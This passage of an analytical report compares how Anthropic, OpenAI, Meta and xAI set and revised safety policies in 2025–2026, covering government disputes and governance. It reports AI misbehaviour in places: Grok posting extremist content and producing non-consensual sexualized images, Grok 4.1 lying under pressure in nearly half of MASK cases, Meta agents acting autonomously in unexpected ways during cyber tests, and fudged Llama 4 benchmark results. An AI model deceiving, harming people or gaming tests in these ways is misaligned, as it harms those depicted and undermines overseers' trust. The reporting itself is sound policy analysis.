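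On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless a court changes the result, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

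### The June withdrawal of two models

Anthropic had another serious conflict with the government on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a license before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented.

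Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, citing a review of the risk that the models could end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on July 1.

The order may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. It came from a different department, concerned foreign access rather than military use, and ended after Anthropic worked with officials on a security review. No public evidence shows that the order was a punishment, though suspicion is understandable because the same administration had tried to cut the company off in February. Either way, the government could take a laboratory's best models off the market overnight, and other companies deciding whether to defy the government would have noticed.

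### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thinks it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

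The argument was strongest while the Pentagon depended on Claude. Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory on the Pentagon's classified networks, and replacing a model that people use for planning takes time. Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer facing an attack could reasonably object to having to call a supplier for permission.

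Anthropic replies that military decisions belong to the military. It says that it never objected to a particular operation and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use, not individual decisions. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This offer answers the charge of seizing a veto well, because a customer who can leave does not have to accept the seller's limits. The reliability objection is even easier to defend, since manufacturers often refuse to sell a product for a purpose they think it cannot safely serve.

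Anthropic's objection to surveillance that the law allows is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because the company was putting its own judgment ahead of the law. But the government also tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic, which went beyond choosing a different supplier. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Congress should decide. He argued that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

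### Why the two companies answered differently

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same legal form, so that does not explain the difference. Neither does control by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained its board majority only after the refusal.

The founders' beliefs are a better explanation. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and Amodei had argued for "bright red lines" against such uses in a January essay. The founders' authority probably helped him accept a large financial risk. But Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also had great authority there, so a powerful founder does not guarantee a refusal. OpenAI's leaders said they shared Anthropic's two limits but were satisfied with weaker contract language and more technical control.

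Concern about staff may also have contributed to Anthropic's refusal. Many people joined the company because of its commitment to safety, and competitors would have hired any who left in protest. Its leaders could expect serious trouble from staff if they gave in, although there is no public evidence that employees threatened to resign. The company's reputation for caution also gave it a commercial reason to refuse, since abandoning a limit it had publicly defended would have made its other promises less credible. In the first weeks, though, the refusal frightened many of the business customers who might have valued that reputation.

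The companies also started from different positions. Anthropic would have had to publicly give up limits it already had, while OpenAI was negotiating its first classified contract and could present any restriction as an achievement. OpenAI also stood to win a customer that Anthropic was losing, and this temptation for competitors makes it costly for a company to hold back alone. OpenAI's request for equal terms for every laboratory suggests it was not simply trying to take Anthropic's place, but the speed of the deal suggests the opportunity mattered.

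Anthropic's refusal shows that a frontier laboratory can turn down a powerful government and continue to grow. It does not show that independent laboratories are generally more willing to do so, because OpenAI, the only other large one, accepted a deal the next day. It also does not show what Anthropic would have done if its revenue had been falling, or if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's ban. Anthropic made its decision about nine months before it sold shares to the public. Its spending commitments to Google and Amazon could now make the same decision harder.

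## Meta and xAI: laboratories under one founder's control

At Meta and xAI, one founder can outvote all the other shareholders, whereas at Anthropic most of the founders would have to agree. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Musk already controlled xAI, so the purchase gave the laboratory a large parent company without changing who made the decisions.

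### Shareholders who cannot set the pace

Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has voted the proposal down each time.

When investors have pressed Zuckerberg, they have often wanted him to spend less. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, publicly urged him to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people the next month, so investors had some influence. On October 30, 2025, Meta's shares fell 11 percent after the company announced a large tax charge and said its AI spending would keep growing quickly. Three months later it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg had said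 in a podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but he thought the risk of moving too slowly was greater.

Musk faced even less pressure from shareholders, because xAI was private and he controlled it. In January 2026 investors put $20 billion into the company while regulators were already asking why its chatbot, Grok, was altering photographs to undress the people in them. The investors evidently did not insist on more caution before investing, but there is no sign that they had demanded less.

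Both founders still need other people's money. xAI was spending far more than it earned before SpaceX bought it, and even Meta has considered a record share sale. Investors can limit how fast a founder builds by refusing to buy new shares, but that doesn't let them choose which safeguards he keeps.

### Meta's first promise to stop

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. *The Information* reported that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's former members would continue to work on responsible AI. Specialists inside a product team can catch a problem earlier, but they work for managers whose job is to launch the product.

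In February 2025 Meta published its first safety framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta would class a model as "high" risk if it gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack, and would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. For models at the "critical" level, Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce the danger.

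The second promise applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, which Meta defined to mean that the attack would not happen without that particular model. If a rival's model could already guide the same attack, Meta would not have to stop. Google's framework lets it consider rivals' models, but Meta built the comparison into the definition of its highest risk level. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the threshold for cyberattacks seemed very high and that the safeguards Meta described were not promising.

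The framework dealt only with catastrophes. Meta's ordinary product reviews handled other dangers, and in May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of those reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. But NPR reported that the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk review organization and said automation had reduced the need for them.

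### Chatbot rules on children

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta confirmed the document was real but said the examples allowing such conversations were mistakes and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

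Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. Two weeks after the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. It announced new parental controls in October. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

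Competition for users may have influenced the rules, though they did not come from a laboratory rushing to release a more capable model. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg had pushed his staff to loosen the chatbots' limits, saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

A lawsuit by New Mexico produced more evidence about Zuckerberg's role. According to a January 2026 Reuters report on the court filings, notes from a meeting in early 2024 recorded that he wanted a less restrictive policy than his staff had proposed and favored "choice and non-censorship". He also thought that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. The notes are secondhand, but they suggest that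 the permissive approach came at least partly from Zuckerberg, whom nobody at Meta could overrule.

### The superintelligence laboratory

Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Some accused the company of manipulating the models' test results. A Meta executive denied that it had trained the models on test questions (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests and that the results were "fudged a little bit". He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

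In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI staff, including some at FAIR, the research laboratory that LeCun had founded in 2013. Meta spared the new group building its most advanced models. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. LeCun left to start a company.

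The cuts weakened FAIR, a group known for publishing its research and giving away its models. FAIR was not a safety team, so the cuts do not show that Meta reduced its safety work. The reorganization looks much like Google's response when Gemini fell behind in 2026, except that Zuckerberg could decide on it alone.

### From open models to closed ones and partly back

For years Meta's main safety argument was that openness is a safeguard. It released the weights of its Llama models so that anyone could run and study them. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them and no single company controls them. He also wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its income the way it would undercut OpenAI's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to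 open source".

Meta released the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). The model was closed, and *Life After Llama* describes it as a pivot away from the company's open-weights strategy.

Meta still supports open models. In August Zuckerberg published a manifesto in favor of them (ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026)). On the same day Meta released an open-weight model, and he asked for lower American barriers to such models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones (Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026)). In October the company released the weights of a much larger, 816-billion-parameter model, which it called the most capable American open-weight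 model so far (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). Three days earlier it had launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without releasing their weights.

Meta now releases the weights of good models but keeps its best ones closed. Caution could explain this, because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain an open model to answer requests it was built to refuse. But Meta also began selling access to its models in 2026, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the best ones closed. The policy would look the same under either motive. If openness is as strong a safeguard as Zuckerberg argued in 2024, outsiders have lost that safeguard for the models where it would matter most.

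### The revised framework

Meta replaced its safety framework the day before it released Muse Spark. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* records the most discussed revision, which changed the measure for "critical" models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

The new label, "Develop with Mitigations", sounds weaker than the rule behind it. If a model reaches the critical level, Meta may continue developing it only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The old framework, which used the label "Stop", also let Meta resume work once it had found adequate safeguards. The change is mainly in emphasis, but emphasis can matter when a company is behind and has to decide quickly. Managers who would have had to justify continuing under "Stop" may now look for safeguards that allow it.

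In other respects the new rules are stricter. A model now reaches the high or critical level if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning it would be a material factor. Meta also measures the danger against a world without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer discount a threat simply because a rival's model already poses it. This closes the largest loophole in the 2025 version and makes Meta's framework firmer than Google's on this point. The new rules also cover the danger of losing control of an AI system.

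Some of the example standards are low, however. Meta suggests that a model's safeguards could pass if the model refuses dangerous biology questions or answers them safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when users try known tricks to get around the safeguards. A persistent attacker could get many harmful answers from a model that met that standard. Meta says it may set higher standards for more capable models.

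The chief AI officer, Wang, must approve each release, so the person who runs the laboratory also decides whether its models are safe enough. A director of alignment and risk carries out the assessments under Wang's supervision. Meta's board oversees the company's compliance in general, but the framework gives neither the board nor any outsider a vote on whether to release a model. Employees can report violations anonymously, and those reports also go to Wang and the director. Meta's framework does at least make clear who is responsible, while Google's names nobody.

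Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the revision "significantly updated and more rigorous". It says the company used to train models on specific situations one by one, but Muse Spark can reason about why something is unsafe and so should handle unfamiliar requests better. Meta also wants to avoid excessive refusals, and promises in its framework to reduce "over‑blocking" of legitimate cybersecurity work. It advertises Muse Spark's lack of ideological bias as a result of its testing.

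### Safety reports for the Muse models

The framework commits Meta to publishing a "preparedness report" for each frontier release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is more than 150 pages long. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a later version, describes interviews in which researchers asked the model about its own training. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents at once to reason for longer, and finds that it has the same risk levels as the original.

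When Meta launched Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, it published a model card but not a full report, which it promised would follow soon with more safety evaluations, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). The card covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards had reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in every area.

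By then customers could already use the model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced immediate access for developers and users of the company's coding tool, and access to the stronger Muse Wonder Full for that tool's subscribers. Meta therefore asked the public to trust its safeguards before it had published all the evidence for them. It still started better than Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released without a model card.

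Meta has also had trouble securing the products built on these models. In August, one day after launching its first coding agent, it reported that its agents had behaved autonomously in unexpected ways during cybersecurity tests (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar admissions.

A personal agent, also called Muse, followed in September. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at the laboratory, explained its protections at length to help users judge how far to trust it (Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). Later that month, it became public that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into the virtual machine, or simulated computer, that Meta assigns to each user. Meta strengthened its warnings, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After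 Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Immediately before the launch, engineers had rushed to fix a different flaw, which could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases (Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*). Meta's checks worked before the launch, but the company had left itself little time to make the fix.

### xAI before SpaceX

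Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its mission. In March 2025 xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, so it already owned a large business before SpaceX acquired it.

xAI was slow to publish safety rules. It joined Google, Meta and others in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and produced a draft framework the following February, but the draft applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and published one in August 2025, about three months late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts xAI among 12 companies with such policies, all of which include some arrangement for accountability and for updates.

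The rules set numerical limits, which makes them easier to check than most, but one limit was very loose. xAI would accept a model that lied in up to half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4.1, released that November, lied in just under half. This fits poorly with Musk's stated aim of building an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible.

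On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized on July 12 for "horrific behavior". The company blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been active for 16 hours and made it copy extremist views from users' posts. The instructions had told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

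xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. It published no model card until August 20, 42 days later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission, although Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The scandal did not cost xAI the Pentagon's business. On July 14 the department announced an agreement with xAI that had the same $200 million ceiling as its rivals' agreements.

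### The sexualized images of early 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or wearing even less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

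On January 9 xAI limited image tools on X to paying subscribers, which critics said turned the abuse into a paid service. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer let any user on X edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterward found that it still produced sexualized images for most of their requests, even when they told it the person had not consented.

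Governments reacted faster than they had in July. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, California's attorney general opened one two days later, and the European Commission opened another on January 26. The timing suggests that the company tightened its limits because of regulators, not because of investors or Musk's own second thoughts.

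Musk accused the critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. He said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced, and that people who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He argues more broadly that a model trained to be politically correct learns to lie, and that a powerful AI that lies would be dangerous. On that view, too many restrictions are themselves a safety problem. The argument has some force for political questions, but it does little to justify allowing fake pictures of real people, because refusing to make them doesn't hide the truth from anyone.

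CNN reported that before the scandal Musk had complained inside xAI about restrictions on Grok, and that three people who worked on safety or on the model's behavior had recently left. Those departures and both of Grok's failures came before SpaceX bought the company.

### What changed after the merger

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on February 2, 2026, valuing xAI at $250 billion and itself at $1 trillion. Musk said the reason was a plan to put data centers in orbit. The deal also gave xAI, which had heavy losses, access to SpaceX's income.

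| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Musk | Musk |
| Money | Private investors, and X's income | SpaceX's other businesses, and public shareholders since June 2026 |
| Safety rules | First full version in August 2025, published voluntarily | California law requires large developers to publish them, since January 2026 |
| Musk's 11 co-founders | Four had left or stepped back | The other seven left by the end of March |
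| Official action over images | Investigations in Britain, California and the European Union | French police searched X's offices on February 3; Ireland's privacy regulator opened an inquiry two weeks later |

SpaceX could be expected to make xAI more careful after acquiring it, but there is little evidence that it did. SpaceX launches astronauts for NASA and satellites for the Pentagon, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had much more to lose from a scandal than xAI did alone. However, the main tightening of Grok's image rules came about three weeks before the acquisition was announced. Safety documents published since then are weak evidence of SpaceX's influence, because California law requires them.

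Former employees described no new caution in the first weeks. One told The Verge in February that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and another said Musk was trying to make the model more "unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Both spoke anonymously. Musk answered that safety is everyone's job at his companies and that he did not want a powerless separate department meant to reassure outsiders. SpaceX's engineering record gives this some credibility, but a rocket failure is visible at once and destroys the company's own rocket, while many of the harms from a chatbot fall on people who never chose to use it.

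The co-founders' departures are the sharpest change after the merger, but they probably had more to do with competition than with safety. In March, when Grok was behind its rivals at coding, Musk said that xAI had not been "built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. SpaceX's May deal to rent data-center capacity to Anthropic also gave SpaceX a way to earn money from AI even if Grok stayed behind.

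The purchase gives little support to the idea that a large parent weakens restraint, because xAI's worst documented failures came before it. It gives no more support to the hope that a parent with more to lose will impose restraint, at least when the same person controls both companies. Meta wrote far more detailed rules and reports than xAI, which shows that a company under its founder's control need not neglect formal safety work. But both companies made their clearest retreats from permissive policies after journalists or users had exposed the results and officials had begun to investigate.

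## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their own safety rules

In 2023 Anthropic made an unusually strict promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI decided that it might adjust its own safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system. People often expect both companies to keep stricter limits than Google or Meta because they have no parent company's products to protect. Both did hold back models in 2026 to their own disadvantage, and OpenAI twice paused training.

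### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). "Scaling" here means making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

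For each level, Anthropic had to protect the model against theft before training it further, and against misuse before letting anyone use it. It would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model at the threshold would become dangerous only after another sixfold increase. A model just under the threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous.

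If a model crossed the threshold before Anthropic's safeguards were ready, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

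Under this version, Anthropic could almost never use its rivals' behavior as an excuse. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote barred the company from treating a model as safer because other companies' models were just as dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. But Anthropic's board could change any of these rules without outside approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

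### Earlier changes to the policy

Anthropic relaxed several rules before the main revision. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finding that it had finished one round three days late, according to Anthropic's list of changes (2026). It also added a clause on competitors, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

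In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. That May, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* drew attention to the change.

Another revision, on May 14, 2025, dropped the requirement that level 3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing it. The argument is fair, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

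Many readers still thought the promise to stop was firm, and Anthropic encouraged them to think so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself on the first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the promise in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the stricter safeguards to the industry list and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

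| Rules | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behavior matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Hardly at all, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Same promise | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at the "high" level; no further development at "critical" | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system, under four conditions |
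| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |

Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for that model's safety, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

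Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it fears. A single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but does not commit it to doing so.

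Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections as an unconditional commitment. It must now also publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a "Risk Report". The report must cover any model used inside the company that poses significantly more risk than its public models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve these reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

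### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic's main argument is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to plan for. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

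Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such evidence would have trouble persuading anyone else to follow. The second reason was that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that no one could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

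Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that meeting the old policy's higher security standards could have required a pause of years. He thought the threat of such a pause was also distorting Anthropic's judgment. Staff were under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had might force the company to stop. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

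Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race as a collective action problem, as Anthropic's policy describes it, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's conditional commitments will rarely take effect, since they depend on competitors who want to be careful. The industry-wide slowdown that Amodei called for in a September essay would then probably need a government to enforce it.

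Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a pause of years than against one of weeks. A company that stopped for years would almost certainly lose its place at the frontier, along with the influence it hopes to use for safety. A company that delayed briefly to finish a safeguard might lose some sales but not its position. The old policy made one promise for both cases, and Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to accept short delays when it dropped the promise to accept long ones.

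### The critics' replies

Few critics wanted Anthropic to obey the old policy regardless of the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. He complained that the company had benefited from a promise it did not keep. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz points to an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

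Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but correctly notes that the policy's text always allowed revisions. Still, some people had decided whether to work for or support Anthropic partly based on what its staff told them, and the right to revise the policy would have meant little to them if employees kept describing it as binding. Mowshowitz concluded, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." But he thought withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it before a release.

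Williams and Freund analyzed the policy for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their view of it was negative at first but became more positive. They valued the Risk Reports, especially those on models that the public cannot yet use, and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they saw a drawback in losing the possibility of a pause, because a company that stopped would show that it took the danger seriously and might prompt governments to act. A report in which a company admitted a high risk and then justified the release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

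They also made a criticism that is hard for Anthropic to answer, because it concerns steps the company could take whatever its competitors did. If Anthropic cannot be safe alone, it should have pushed harder for regulation that binds everyone. It could also have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Anthropic released the new policy on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the two. The timing is weak evidence that the ultimatum caused the change, because Karnofsky had already spent about a year pushing for it and the policy did not govern military use. Two days later Anthropic refused to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance, which it would probably not have done if it had been trying to please the Pentagon. Anthropic kept those limits under an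 immediate threat, although it had dropped its promise to stop before ever having to act on it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas of danger. It would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated critical. The company's leaders made these decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the board could reverse them.

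Five months later OpenAI closed the team assigned to solve the longer-term problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team the fifth of its computing power promised in 2023. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic within two weeks.

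OpenAI substantially revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version keeps the high and critical levels but tracks different dangers. For example, OpenAI no longer requires tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The most disputed change was a sentence that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system with weaker protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

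OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for the adjustment. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The duty to announce is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it. The last condition may require very little, since a company can easily have better safeguards than a competitor with almost none.

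Anthropic adopted a similar clause six months before OpenAI and attracted much less attention. The written policies of both independent laboratories therefore made their safeguards depend partly on rivals before the 2026 revision. Google's framework has a comparable clause, while Meta's current one gives the company less room to relax its safeguards because a competitor has been careless. These written rules do not support the belief that smaller laboratories keep stricter limits.

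OpenAI's framework had another weakness that became important in 2026. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a model at the "Critical" capability level would need.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

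The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small simulated company network, so the danger was not just marketing.

Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. Version 3.0 had removed references to cyber operations two months earlier, as Williams and Freund noted, so Anthropic's leaders could have released the model without breaking a rule. They restricted it on their own judgment, which fits Mowshowitz's view that a laboratory is more likely to take a stand now than to keep a promise to take one later.

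The restriction was short. Anthropic had released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by June 12, when the Commerce Department's order led the company to disable them. Defenders had at most about nine weeks before that release, though Anthropic had used some of the time to develop safeguards.

No rival clearly gained from the delay. OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model a week later, but also limited it to vetted defenders. Anthropic gave up some sales, though perhaps fewer than it seems, because it might have struggled to serve a large model to everyone. Its May deal to rent SpaceX's data centers suggests that it was short of computing power that spring.

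### OpenAI's two pauses

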